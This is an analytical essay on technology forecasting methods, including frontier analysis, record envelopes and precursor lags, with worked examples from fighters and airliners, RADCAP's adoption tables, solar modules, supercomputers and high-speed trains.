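When products are judged on more than one measure, the frontier is the set of best available combinations. Data envelopment analysis, which operations researchers developed in the 1970s to compare the efficiency of organisations, finds this set without assigning fixed weights to the measures. It compares each product with the best mix of other products and calculates how far ahead or behind the product is on all measures at once.

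The method compares engine C with a mix of A and B, the two engines that already existed. A mix with slightly more B than A gives 15.3 g and 68 hours, the same ratio as C, and C beats it by about 17.5% on both measures. The mix is a weighted average, so the method assumes that engineers could have built an engine between A and B. The method also puts engine D on the frontier because no other engine matches its acceleration, even though D wears out in ten hours. Analysts who consider such products unrepresentative can limit the weight given to any single measure.

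Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006), in *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, estimated the rate of progress from 19 American fighters that first flew between 1944 and 1959. They used four measures from an earlier study by Joseph Martino: top speed, flying hours between failures, payload, and the range of missiles that can hit targets beyond the pilot's sight. Whenever a new jet advanced the frontier of performance, they converted the advance into an annual rate. Their published forecasts imply an overall rate of about 7% a year.

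They then used the specifications of seven later fighters to calculate when the frontier should reach each one. The F-15, for example, was about 3.3 times as good as the best comparable mix of 1950s jets, an improvement that takes about 18 years at 7% a year. The jets in the mix dated from around 1956, so the forecast was 1974, two years after the F-15 first flew. For comparison, they also made forecasts with Martino's regression model, a formula with one fixed weight for each measure, fitted to the same 19 aircraft.

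| Fighter | Actual first flight | Frontier forecast | Regression forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 1964 | 1959 |
| F-14 | 1971 | 1977 | 1963 |
| F-5E | 1971 | 1978 | 1976 |
| F-15 | 1972 | 1974 | 1968 |
| F-16 | 1974 | 1972 | 1968 |
| F-18 | 1978 | 1976 | 1972 |
| F-20 | 1982 | 1978 | 1975 |

The frontier forecasts missed by an average of 3.7 years and the regression forecasts by 6.4. The frontier result is good for forecasts up to 23 years ahead, but the test was easier than a real forecast made in 1960. Martino had chosen the four measures using data on all 26 aircraft, including later ones such as the F-20, whose specifications an analyst in 1960 would not have known. Seven aircraft are also too few to show that the frontier method would usually be more accurate.

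Its largest error, seven years, was for the F-5E. On the four measures, this small fighter looked very advanced for 1971. Its designers had sacrificed range, which was not one of the measures. At 120 miles, the F-5E's range was the shortest in the comparison. Using several measures helps only if they include the one that designers gave up. Forecasters can't add every measure they think of, because the method needs many more products than measures. The right measures also change over time. Inman and colleagues noted that a model of fighters after 1982 would probably need to include stealth, on which governments publish little.

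### The case for record points

Plotting the average product instead of the best one mixes technical progress with what buyers choose to do with it. New American cars and light trucks averaged about 22 miles per gallon in 1987 and about 19 in 2004. Engines became considerably more efficient in those years, but buyers moved to heavier and more powerful vehicles. A forecaster who used average fuel economy to measure engine technology would have concluded that the technology was getting worse.

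*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), which MIT engineer Christopher Magee co-wrote, defines a technology's long-term rate of improvement as the trend in performance across its record-breaking products. The trend covers the whole technology, not just one company's products or one generation of a device. This is an envelope curve, applied much more systematically than in the 1960s.

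In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014), Magee, Basnet and colleagues examined 28 technologies and found that growth at a constant annual percentage fitted the performance data well for every one. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) reports that the rates vary widely and that the data contain 73 separate performance measures.

A growing number of attempts alone is unlikely to explain these trends. Magee and colleagues, who used patents as one measure of inventive effort, also found that in some of the technologies performance grew exponentially although the number of patents did not. If ability had stayed the same and attempts had continued at a steady rate, records drawn from a bell curve would have risen more and more slowly.

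The choice of measure also makes these trends more trustworthy than a curve of top speeds. TechNext's *Why do technology improvement rates matter?*, written by a company that sells predictions of such rates, recommends measuring a technical benefit per unit of some resource, such as an engine's power per kilogram or per dollar. An engineer cannot improve power per kilogram just by building a bigger engine. TechNext adds that different measures of one technology tend to improve at similar rates, even when their levels are far apart. Lithium-ion batteries, for instance, store more energy for their weight than lead-acid ones but cost more. If that holds generally, a single well-chosen measure can give a fair estimate of the pace of progress, though it wouldn't show which combination of qualities a customer can buy.

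Gembris and colleagues would object to throwing away the other results. They preferred each year's best to the record-breaking years alone, because the additional data give better estimates of the mean and spread. They wanted to know whether athletes were improving at all, and a slight improvement is easy to confuse with luck. Magee's group studies technologies that improve many times over, where luck matters less. The best data therefore depend on the question:

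| Data | Question they can answer |
|---|---|
| Record-breaking results | What has anyone shown to be feasible so far, and how fast has that limit moved? |
| Best result of each year | Can anyone still do it, and is the top of the field improving? |
| All attempts, including failures | How likely is the next attempt to reach a given level? |
| Best combinations of several measures | What must a designer give up to get more of one quality? |
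| Average of products, weighted by use | What do ordinary users get, after their own choices and budgets? |

Only the last row describes deployed performance directly. Predicting everyday use from record data requires an assumption about how the two are related, such as a fixed number of years between a record and a product that matches it.

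## Forecasting airliner speed from military aircraft speed

For much of the twentieth century, air forces reached a given speed some years before airlines did. Ralph Lenz, who worked on forecasting for the US Air Force, turned this lag into a forecasting method. In his MIT master's thesis, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting* (1959), he set out to replace informal judgement with explicit procedures. In a 1962 Air Force report, he plotted combat and transport aircraft on one chart and used the combat line as a guide to the transport line.

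An airliner speed forecast based on military aircraft speed is a precursor forecast, which predicts that one series will reach the values of a leading series after a lag. Potter and Dieterly (1974), in *Methods for Predicting and Assessing the Impact of Technology*, class such methods as forecasting by analogy because the forecaster uses the relationship between the variable of interest and another variable. A precursor forecast gives a date for regular use, whereas an envelope curve over record speeds predicts only what somebody will achieve.

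The procedure has four steps:

1. Plot the top speeds of combat aircraft by year on a logarithmic scale and draw a straight line through them.
2. Do the same for transport aircraft.
3. Choose a speed that both lines have passed and measure the horizontal distance between them. That distance is the lag in years.
4. To date a faster airliner, find the year in which combat aircraft reached its speed and add the lag.

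The last step is attractive because much of the forecast relies on speeds that military aircraft have already reached. If airliners trail combat aircraft by 13 years, combat aircraft have already flown at every speed that airliners should reach in the next 13 years. The forecaster needs to extend the military trend only for forecasts beyond that period.

Hawxhurst applied the same reasoning to the Soviet Union in fields where it trailed the United States. He argued that Soviet capability should not surprise American planners for a period equal to the lag divided by the relative Soviet effort. If the Soviet Union was six years behind and working one and a half times as hard, they could forecast its capability four years ahead. The rule assumes that the follower wants the same capabilities as the leader, which is a fair assumption for two rival air forces but much less safe for an air force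 and an airline.

### A worked example

Four pairs of aircraft are enough to try the method. The speeds are approximate, and they are top speeds for the combat aircraft but cruising speeds for the airliners, so the lags are somewhat longer than a comparison of top speeds would give.

| Speed | Combat aircraft | Airliner | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 mph | Boeing YB-9 bomber, flying in 1931 | Boeing 247, in service 1933 | 2 years |
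| 310 mph | Curtiss P-36 fighter, in service 1938 | Lockheed Constellation, in service 1946 | 8 years |
| 560 mph | Lockheed P-80 fighter, in service 1945 | Boeing 707, in service 1958 | 13 years |
| 1,350 mph (Mach 2) | Lockheed F-104 fighter, in service 1958 | Concorde, in service 1976 | 18 years |

A forecaster at the end of the 1950s would have had the data in the first three rows and the data for the F-104. The simplest forecast is that the lag stays at its latest value of 13 years, which puts a Mach 2 airliner in 1971.

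But the lag was clearly growing, and the two fitted lines give a way to allow for that. Let combat speeds on these lines double every D₁ years and airliner speeds every D₂ years. If the lag is L₀ at some speed v₀, then at a higher speed v it is

L = L₀ + (D₂ − D₁) × log₂(v / v₀)

The last term is the number of doublings between the two speeds. If both kinds of aircraft take the same time to double their speed, the lag stays constant. If airliners take longer, the lag grows with each doubling by the difference in doubling times.

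In the table, combat aircraft went from 190 to 560 mph in 14 years, doubling in speed every nine years. Airliners took 25 years to cover the same range, or 16 years per doubling. The lag therefore grew by about seven years each time speed doubled. Mach 2 is roughly one and a quarter doublings above 560 mph, so the lag there should be about 22 years, which moves the forecast to 1980.

Concorde entered service in 1976, between the two predicted dates. An error of four or five years is small for a forecast almost two decades ahead, but three pairs of aircraft are weak evidence for a trend, and anyone choosing the pairs today already knows the outcome. The Second World War also delayed civil aviation between the first and second rows.

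Robert Cockburn, who worked at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, saw less of a difference between the two lines. He wrote in *A New Phase in Aviation?* that military and civil speeds had both doubled every decade for more than 50 years, which would make the lag constant. But he did not recommend extending either line, because he thought that the causes of the growth had changed, that economic considerations increasingly dominated innovation, and that prediction needed a new basis.

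### Ayres's chart and its Mach 2.7 transport

Robert Ayres drew a similar chart, which Hawxhurst reproduces to illustrate how one class of machine can be the precursor of another. It marks individual fighters, bombers and transports, with one trend line for combat aircraft and a lower one for transports. The time axis runs to 2000, and the chart includes a transport at Mach 2.7, or about 1,780 mph.

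The point at Mach 2.7 on the chart is probably the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner designed to fly at that speed. If so, the aircraft was still only planned, and at a much earlier stage than the airliners below it on the line. The US government was paying Boeing to develop it when Ayres published his textbook in 1969. Congress ended the funding in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype.

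No airliner has entered service at Mach 2.7. The SR-71 reconnaissance jet, which exceeded that speed, was in service by 1966. Counting from that year, the two versions of the lag in the worked example would have predicted a matching airliner in 1979 or around 1991. Concorde and the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 flew at about Mach 2, and every other jet airliner has been subsonic. The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, cruises at about the same speed as the 747 did in 1970.

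Military aircraft speed, the leading series, also failed to rise as forecasters expected. Air forces stopped buying ever faster aircraft once missiles could reach them at any height they flew, and designers turned to stealth, sensors and range. The F-35, which entered US service in 2015, has a top speed of about Mach 1.6, lower than that of the F-104 in 1958. A precursor forecast made in 1969 for airliner speed in 2000 depended on combat aircraft speeds from the 1970s and 1980s, which forecasters had to extrapolate and got wrong.

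### Why the lag in speed kept growing

The US government returned to Lenz's chart ten years after he published it. *R&D Contributions to Aviation Progress* (Paulisick, 1972) reported on RADCAP, a joint study by the Defense Department, NASA and the Department of Transportation of military research's contributions to civil aviation since 1925. John Paulisick, an Air Force colonel, and his working group found that these contributions were large. Boeing had derived its 247 airliner from its 1931 bomber, and much of the 707 from its experience with the B-47 and B-52 bombers. The armed forces had also paid for about 70% of the 51 major advances the group listed.

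Airliner speed was awkward to forecast from military aircraft speed because the lag between them changed over time. Paulisick's group reported that airliners had taken longer and longer to match the speed of combat aircraft. The lag shortened somewhat when jet airliners arrived in the late 1950s, but it soon began to lengthen again. According to the group, the lag grew because higher speeds were progressively harder and more expensive for transports to reach, and because speed mattered less to a transport than to a combat aircraft.

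The lag grew partly because the fastest aircraft suddenly got faster. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until just before 1956, when the British Fairey Delta 2 beat it by the equivalent of 19 years of progress at that rate. From then until 1965, the record rose by an average of 129 mph a year. Fighters in regular service made a similar jump, so airliners would have had to do the same just to keep the lag constant.

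The histories of individual engines support the second reason. Paulisick lists military engines beside their civil versions, with first-flight dates. The J-75 first flew in May 1956 and powered the F-105 and F-106, both of which could reach Mach 2. Its civil version first flew two and a half years later and went into a long-range model of the 707. The J-79 powered the F-104, and its civil version went into the Convair 880, another subsonic airliner. Airlines therefore got the engines of Mach 2 fighters within a few years, but used them to fly at around 600 mph. A supersonic airliner would also have needed a different airframe and further engine development.

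Airlines used new technology to carry more people further at a lower cost, and for a long time higher speed helped them do that. Rosenberg and Thompson, in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, multiplied each airliner's speed by its number of seats and found that the product had risen enough for operating cost per passenger-mile to fall with each successive aircraft. A faster airliner makes more trips with the same crew and capital. As long as speed reduced costs, airlines had a commercial reason to follow the trend in military aircraft speed, and a forecaster could do well without charting cost. But the forecast depended on that relationship between speed and cost, and the chart would not have shown if it had ended.

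In its March 1972 version of the chart, the RADCAP working group added a separate line for subsonic transports. This split the civil trend in two, with supersonic aircraft on the upper branch. Forecasters could no longer rely on the combat line alone and also had to predict which branch airlines would take, which depended on fuel, noise and fares.

Paulisick's group nevertheless expected the supersonic branch to matter. With Concorde and the Tu-144 on the way, they wrote, "another step change in this relationship appears at hand". Both aircraft had flown by then, though neither was carrying passengers. In a different chapter from the chart, the group ranked noise as civil aviation's most urgent research problem and noted that supersonic transports still faced objections over noise and pollution of the upper atmosphere, so it had most of the information it needed to doubt the step change.

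### RADCAP's lag tables

RADCAP also measured lags for each of its 51 advances. For each advance, the working group gave the year of an especially significant event in the United States, such as a successful demonstration, and the years of first military and first civil use. It then averaged the lags by period.

| Period of the advance | Number of advances | Average lag to military use | Average lag to civil use | Advances in the civil average |
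|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925–40 | 14 | 2.79 years | 3.57 years | 14 |
| 1941–50 | 13 | 3.46 years | 8.10 years | 10 |
| 1951–60 | 12 | 2.91 years | 5.36 years | 11 |
| 1961–72 | 12 | 3.00 years | 3.67 years | 3 |

Judging by the civil averages, airlines seem to have become slow to adopt new technology in the 1940s and to have recovered by the 1960s. Paulisick suggests that they improved in the 1950s partly because more of that decade's advances were in support equipment and manufacturing, where a failure is less likely to endanger a flight. Airlines waited longer for engines and airframes to complete their tests.

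The working group also left every advance that airlines had not yet used out of its averages, a more basic problem that appears only in the last column. The individual dates of the remaining advances reproduce the published figures. Their lags total 81 years over ten advances for the 1940s, 59 years over eleven for the 1950s, and 11 years over three for the 1960s.

That excludes three advances from the 1940s. Two of them, supersonic flight and the delta wing (the triangular wing that suits it), are the most relevant to forecasting supersonic airliners. Omitting the third, ground-based weather radar, is reasonable because the government ran the radars and airlines had no need to. The last average is based on a quarter of its period's advances: microelectronics, with a lag of eight years; high-bypass turbofan engines, with a lag of three; and a method of clearing cold fog, with no lag. United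 Airlines developed the fog method itself, dropping crushed dry ice from light aircraft, so it had no military adoption to wait for.

Civil aviation also adopted some advances before the military did. Of the 38 advances with a date for both kinds of use, the military came first in 22, civil aviation came first in eight, and the dates were the same for the other eight. Airliners had retractable landing gear in 1930, for instance, a year before any military aircraft in the tables.

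### Lags that had not ended

A lag is censored if it has not ended when the data are collected. In 1972, for example, airlines still had no supersonic flights 25 years after Chuck Yeager first broke the sound barrier, so the lag was more than 25 years, if it was ever going to end. Leaving out such a lag discards this lower bound and biases the average downwards.

The bias is worst for recent advances. A table compiled in 1972 could record a lag of at most seven years for an advance from 1965. Advances that took longer had not yet been adopted, so the recent rows could contain only quick adoptions. A similar table compiled in almost any year would make adoption of the latest technologies look fast.

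One easy check is to treat the unfinished lags as if they had all ended in 1972, which gives the lowest possible average for the complete data. Another is to count how many advances reached civil use within a fixed period, such as five years, excluding any too recent to have had the full period.

| Period of the advance | RADCAP's civil average | Lowest possible average | In civil use within five years |
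|---|---|---|---|
| 1925–40 | 3.57 years | 3.57 years | 10 of 14 |
| 1941–50 | 8.10 years | 11.1 years | 2 of 12 |
| 1951–60 | 5.36 years | 6.5 years | 8 of 12 |
| 1961–72 | 3.67 years | 5.4 years | 2 of 9 |

The five-year count changes the last row most. It puts civil aviation's use of the advances of the 1960s much closer to its use of those of the 1940s, whereas the published average makes it about as quick as in the 1930s. Nine advances are too few to measure the rate well, but they are enough to show that the published average is not evidence of a recovery. Military use slowed too, although its published averages barely change. About 85% of advances were used within five years in each of the first three periods, compared with five out of nine in the last.

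Paulisick's overall civil average of 5.17 years has a smaller flaw. It is the mean of the four period averages, so the three advances in the last row count as much as the fourteen in the first. Pooling all 38 lags gives 5.29 years. Neither figure is much use for predicting when a new kind of airliner will enter service. For example, adding five years to the date of Yeager's flight in October 1947 would have put supersonic airliners in service around the end of 1952.

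### The chance of use

An average lag answers the question of how long adoption took in the cases where it happened. A forecaster usually wants to know how likely a technology is to be in use by a certain date, and that depends on two quantities:

chance of use within t years = p × F(t)

Here p is the share of technologies that ever come into use, and F(t) is the share of those with a lag of at most t.

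Ten of the twelve 1940s advances that civil aviation could have used were in use by 1972, so the estimate of p is 10/12, or 83%. Eight of those ten lags lasted ten years or less, so F(10) is 80%. The estimated chance of civil use within ten years is therefore 83% × 80%, or 67%, compared with the 80% a forecaster would have estimated from the completed lags alone.

The answer for ten years is fairly secure, because every advance in that group had already had more than 20 years to come into use. If the last two advances had come into use in 1973, p would have risen to 100% and F(10) would have fallen to 8/12, but their product would still have been 67%. Over longer periods, most of the uncertainty comes from p. For the advances of 1961–72, the final value of p could have been anywhere from 25%, if airlines never adopted another one, to 100%. Averaging the three finished lags more carefully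 would not have narrowed that range.

Later events settled some of the nine cases that had no civil date in RADCAP's 1972 table. Fly-by-wire, in which electrical signals replace mechanical links between the pilot's controls and the wing and tail surfaces, reached a mass-produced airliner, the Airbus A320, in 1988. That was 18 years after the date the table lists for it. Air forces flew hundreds of aircraft with swing wings, which pivot to suit low or high speeds, but no airliner with them has ever entered service.

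The formula also depends on what counts as use, which RADCAP defined loosely. Four of the ten completed lags from the 1940s, for the turbojet, the swept wing, the thrust reverser and titanium, end in 1954, when the prototype of the Boeing 707 first flew. The 707 did not enter passenger service until 1958, and using that date raises the average lag from 8.1 to 9.7 years. Some military dates have the same problem. The turbojet's date is 1942, for an experimental jet that was too slow and short-ranged for quantity production. Novick and Pardee had warned against mixing development steps in this way three years before RADCAP.

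A technology that has entered airline service may still not be widely adopted. Like Martino, Hetman, in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, separates first operational use from wide adoption, and Concorde achieved only the first. Its first passenger flights, on 21 January 1976, ended the two longest lags in RADCAP's tables, 29 years for supersonic flight and 31 for the delta wing. Including them brings the average lag for the 1940s to 11.75 years, even with the 707 prototype's dates left unchanged. But anyone who took these two entries to mean that the technologies had been adopted as widely as the jet engine would have badly misjudged how people travelled.

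### What Concorde needed besides speed

Britain and France built 20 Concordes, including prototypes and test aircraft, but only 14 entered airline service, seven each with British Airways and Air France. At the time of the RADCAP study, airlines held options on more than 70. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, five months after the study came out, and the other foreign airlines followed. The Tu-144 did worse, carrying passengers for only about seven months in 1977 and 1978.

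Fuel was a large part of the trouble, because a transatlantic Concorde flight burned roughly a ton for each of its 100 or so seats, several times as much as a 747, and oil prices had roughly quadrupled by early 1974. Concorde's speed also didn't make up for its small cabin. A full Concorde at 1,350 mph produced about 135,000 passenger-miles per hour, less than half as many as a full 747. Rosenberg and Thompson had found that the product of speed and seats was rising far enough to bring down costs, but it fell with Concorde.

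Noise and limited range left Concorde few routes where its speed was useful. In 1973 the US government banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, which ruled out supersonic service between New York and Los Angeles. Noise also led New York's airport authority to bar Concorde from Kennedy airport, its most valuable destination, until November 1977. The aircraft could not cross the Pacific without refueling. That left the North Atlantic, where passengers would pay for the hours saved, as the only market where it could do well for long. In 1997 a round trip between London and New York cost about $8,000, more than thirty times the cheapest scheduled fare.

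Enough people paid the fare to keep Concorde flying until 2003, so it was a working service and not just a demonstration. British Airways carried about 2.5 million passengers on Concorde over 27 years. The world's airlines carried more than a hundred times as many in 1970 alone, at less than half the speed.

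## Where products followed the records and where they did not

Airliner speeds followed those of military aircraft up to about 600 mph, and only Concorde and the Tu-144 went beyond that. Solar cells, supercomputers and high-speed trains also have one data series for records and another for products or services in regular use.

People usually explain why products catch up with records in one of three ways. Buyers may be paying for the kind of performance shown on the chart. The record may come from a design that a factory can reproduce. Or cost may fall as output grows, until ordinary buyers can afford what only a laboratory or government could before.

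### Silicon solar modules

A solar cell's efficiency is the share of sunlight's energy that it turns into electricity. A module is a finished panel of many cells under glass. The best-known chart of record cells comes from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies in 2025. Martin Green of the University of New South Wales and his colleagues also publish tables of records twice a year. The June 2026 edition lists efficiencies of 28.1% for the best large silicon cell and 26.4% for the best large silicon module, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). The best modules on sale at the end of 2025 had ratings of about 25%, and ordinary new ones about 22–23%.

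The best product trails the record cell by only about three percentage points of efficiency, but the lag in years is long. Green's laboratory made a 20% silicon cell in 1985 and, in 1999, one that rates 25% by today's measurement standard. The best modules reached 20% around 2011 and 25% in 2025, about 26 years later in each case. Typical modules did not reach 20% until about 2020, 35 years after the cell.

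Products caught up at 25% partly because the record rose by only about half a percentage point between 1999 and 2014. *Highlights of mainstream solar cell efficiencies in 2025* gives the theoretical limit for silicon cells as 29.4%, so the record has little room left to rise. Near a limit, a small gap in performance can represent a lag of decades, and even slowly improving products will eventually get close to the record.

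The lag is far shorter when measured from record modules instead of record cells. PV Tech's *efficiency record* lists a 25.44% efficient silicon module that the Chinese manufacturer Trinasolar made in January 2025, and modules with about 25% efficiency went on sale the same year.

Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in measurement. During a record test, a mask shades the module's edges so that the measured area excludes the frame and insulating border, whereas a product's rating normally covers the whole panel. If the masked strip were 1.5 cm wide all round, the 26.4% module would be about 25.3% efficient over its full area, hardly better than modules on sale.

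### Perovskite-silicon tandems

Perovskites are a family of crystals that manufacturers can lay down as a thin film. A tandem cell has a perovskite layer on top of silicon, and each layer absorbs the part of the spectrum it converts best. Tandems have passed silicon's theoretical limit, but they lose more of their efficiency on the way from a small cell to a full-sized module. These are all records from the June 2026 tables:

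| Technology | Best cell | Best large module | Share of efficiency kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 28.1% (140 cm²) | 26.4% (1.9 m²) | 94% |
| Perovskite-silicon tandem | 35.2% (1 cm²) | 29.4% (1.7 m²) | 84% |
| Perovskite alone | 28.0% (0.05 cm²) | 19.3% (0.72 m²) | 69% |

The perovskite cell in the last row is the smallest size eligible for the tables. It is level with silicon on a chart of cell records, but the best large perovskite module is about seven percentage points less efficient than the best large silicon module.

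Early in a technology's development, even a slight increase in size can reduce efficiency substantially. PV Tech's *Record 25.5% efficiency for CIGS-perovskite tandem solar cell* describes a tandem cell that uses a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium instead of silicon. The record cell covered about 1 cm². When the researchers made a mini-module of just over 2 cm² from similar materials, its efficiency was about 19.7%.

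The British company Oxford PV shipped the first commercial perovskite-silicon tandem modules in 2024, with an efficiency of 24.5%. Tandem cells had passed that level in 2018, so the lag to first sale was only six years. But the quantities were small, and the modules were barely more efficient than the best silicon ones. The record tandem cell was already about ten percentage points more efficient than the modules Oxford PV shipped.

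A buyer also has to know how long the module will last, because perovskites tend to break down under heat, moisture and light. If a module starts at efficiency e and loses a fixed share d of its original output each year, its total output over N years is proportional to

e × N × (1 − dN/2)

Manufacturers commonly guarantee silicon modules for about 30 years, with output falling by around 0.4% a year. At that rate, the record silicon module would average 94% of its original output, equivalent to a constant efficiency of 24.8%. The record tandem module would produce as much electricity over the same period if its output fell by about 1% a year. At 3% a year, it would produce about 35% less than the silicon module, despite being 11% more efficient when new.

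A chart of efficiency records doesn't show how well a cell holds up over time. *Device Performance of Emerging Photovoltaic Materials (Version 6)* (2026), a survey of perovskite and other newer cells, therefore lists the energy that devices yield in stability tests separately from their efficiency. These tests are still short compared with 30 years on a roof, and field data that long can't yet exist for a product that first went on sale in 2024.

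### The first and the 500th supercomputer

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Its test, High Performance Linpack, times a machine as it solves a huge set of linear equations and gives a score in arithmetic operations per second. A teraflop is a trillion operations per second, a petaflop is a thousand teraflops, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. The 500th machine is not an everyday computer, but it shows what a university or a medium-sized company might buy.

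In 1997, ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories became the first machine to lead the TOP500 list with more than a teraflop (TOP500, 1997). The 500th machine on the list passed a teraflop eight years later (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2005). The same lag for a petaflop was 11 years, from IBM's Roadrunner in 2008 (TOP500, *June 2008*, 2008) to the 500th machine in 2019 (TOP500, 2019). The Chinese machine Tianhe-1A led the list in 2010 at 2.57 petaflops (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2010). The 500th machine had passed that speed by June 2026, when it was at 2.66 petaflops (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026), so the lag had grown to about 15 years.

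The lag grew because the bottom of the list slowed down. The speed of the 500th machine rose by about 62% a year between 2005 and 2019. It then rose by only about 15% a year, reaching 2.857 petaflops in November 2026 (ServerNews, *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом*, 2026), while the record kept growing by more than 40% a year. The leading machine was about 145 times as fast as the 500th in June 2019, and the current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, is about 770 times as fast.

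A forecast for the next milestone depends heavily on whether this change lasts. In June 2022, the American machine Frontier became the first on the list to pass an exaflop. If performance at 500th place returns to its old growth rate, it will reach an exaflop around 2039, 17 years after Frontier. At the recent rate it will take until about 2069, 47 years after Frontier, although that date is not a serious prediction.

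The list also has gaps that make both series less certain. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* reports that China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021 and probably had exascale computers well before LineShine appeared. The true records may therefore have been set earlier than the list shows, and the lags may be longer. The slowdown at the lower end of the list may partly reflect a move to machines that are never submitted. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. Some organisations that would once have bought a supercomputer now rent time from such companies. TOP500 (2026) reports 27 new machines in November, the fewest in the list's history.

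The lag almost disappears for speed per watt. The most efficient machine on the June 2026 list was KAIROS at the University of Toulouse, which ranked 445th for speed. It delivered about 73 gigaflops (billions of operations per second) per watt, compared with about 52 for LineShine. KAIROS is also faster than the record-breaking Tianhe-1A and uses about one-ninetieth of the power.

KAIROS can do this because it uses the same family of hardware as JUPITER, Europe's first exascale machine. Total speed depends on how many processors the owner can pay for, while speed per watt depends mostly on the design. Small buyers therefore get the new design quickly but reach the record machine's total speed much later, if at all. The Italian energy company Eni, for instance, bought a machine with the same architecture as El Capitan, the American computer that led the list until LineShine overtook it. Eni's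 machine is a little under a third as fast.

### Linpack and HPCG

When the 500th machine catches up on Linpack, its users don't necessarily get the same gain in their own work. In *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*, Dongarra and Heroux (2013) argued that Linpack had once ranked machines much as real applications did, but no longer did so reliably. Jack Dongarra had helped create both Linpack and the TOP500.

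The difference comes from how often a computer has to fetch data. On a Linpack problem of size N, the arithmetic grows with N³ but the data moved grows only with N², so on a large problem processors can spend most of their time calculating. Many scientific programs, such as simulations based on differential equations, do only a few calculations with each number they fetch, and they fetch numbers in an irregular order, so their speed depends on the memory and the connections between processors.

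Dongarra and Heroux gave the example of Titan, the leading machine of November 2012. In its Linpack run, graphics processors did all the arithmetic and held all the data. Real programs newly moved to Titan typically ran on its ordinary processors and sent selected calculations to the graphics processors. Dongarra and Heroux warned that a machine designed to reach an exaflop on Linpack quickly might be very unattractive for real work.

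They proposed a second test, High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), in which calculations and memory traffic both grow in proportion to N. The June 2026 scores are far lower:

| Machine | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as a share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
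| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |

Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, ranks ninth on Linpack and third on HPCG with scores it reached in 2020. In the six years since, the Linpack record has risen fivefold and the HPCG record by less than 40%. A forecaster who used Linpack to predict the speed of memory-bound simulations over those years would have greatly overestimated the gains.

HPCG does not directly measure everyday use either. HPCG Benchmark's *HPCG, HPL, STREAMS* calls Linpack and HPCG "bookends". Linpack is an optimistic target that a few applications can approach, for example in materials science, and HPCG is close to a lower bound for many others. A user whose program falls between the two needs to test that program.

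### High-speed trains

Trains have the longest lags of the three technologies. The table compares runs on steel wheels with the first timetabled services at the same speed or higher.

| Test speed | Test run | First service | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 mph | AEG railcar, Germany, 1903 | Tokyo–Osaka, 1964 | 61 years |
| 205 mph | French electric locomotive, 1955 | Beijing–Tianjin, at 217 mph, 2008 | 53 years |
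| 236 mph | French TGV, 1981 | None by the end of 2025 | More than 44 years |
| 320 mph | French TGV, 1990 | None by the end of 2025 | More than 35 years |
| 357 mph | French TGV, April 2007 | None by the end of 2025 | More than 18 years |

The 2007 record train was a heavily modified TGV. Its engineers ran two power cars with only three carriages between them, added motors under the carriages, fitted larger wheels and roughly doubled the normal power. They also raised the voltage in the overhead line and tightened the wire. The train ran on a new line that had not yet opened to the public. When the line opened, passenger trains ran on it at 199 mph.

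Testing and service are much more closely connected for China's CR450. China unveiled two prototypes in December 2024, and one reached 281 mph in trials in the autumn of 2025. The planned service speed is 249 mph (400 km/h). At the end of 2025, the trains had not finished the 600,000 km of trial running required before they could carry passengers. The fastest timetabled trains on steel wheels still ran at 217 mph, as they had in 2008.

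Railways routinely test a new train somewhat above its intended speed to check that it has a safety margin. The test speed of China's CR450 was about 13% higher than its planned service speed, compared with 80% for the French run of 2007. The CR450 test is therefore a better guide to the speed passengers will get, although the French run stands out more on a chart of test speeds.

A Japanese maglev train, which magnets hold above the track, reached 375 mph in April 2015 with railway company staff on board. The company plans to run similar trains between Tokyo and Nagoya at about 314 mph, but it has delayed the opening from 2027 to the mid-2030s at the earliest, largely because of a dispute over a tunnel. In December 2025, a Chinese military university accelerated a test sled of about a tonne to 435 mph in two seconds. This was a record for maglev propulsion, but the acceleration was about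 ten times that of gravity, which is too high for a passenger train.

Shanghai is the one place where a maglev service came close to a record soon after it was set. Its German-designed trains reached 311 mph in a test in November 2003, and from the following year they carried passengers at up to 268 mph, faster than any other scheduled train in the world. But the line is only 19 miles long, so the high speed saved little time. In 2021 the operator cut the maximum to 186 mph, which is slower than an ordinary Chinese express.

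### Testing the explanations

Trains fit well with the idea that products follow records when buyers pay for the plotted measure. Passengers pay to save time, but each increase in speed saves less of it. On a 300-mile journey, going from 100 to 200 mph saves 90 minutes, but going from 200 to 300 mph saves only 30 more. Air resistance also rises with the square of speed. The CR450's makers say they have cut resistance by 22% compared with current trains, which is roughly enough to cancel the extra drag of running at 249 mph instead of 217.

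Solar modules fit this explanation less well. Most buyers care about the price of electricity, and for many years a cheap 15%-efficient module was a better purchase than an expensive 20% one. Efficiency still helps, since a 25% module needs a fifth less area, glass and mounting than a 20% module for the same power. That may be why products followed the records, but slowly. Supercomputer buyers pay for computing speed, and the 500th-ranked machine followed the first, but this explanation can't by itself account for the doubling of the lag.

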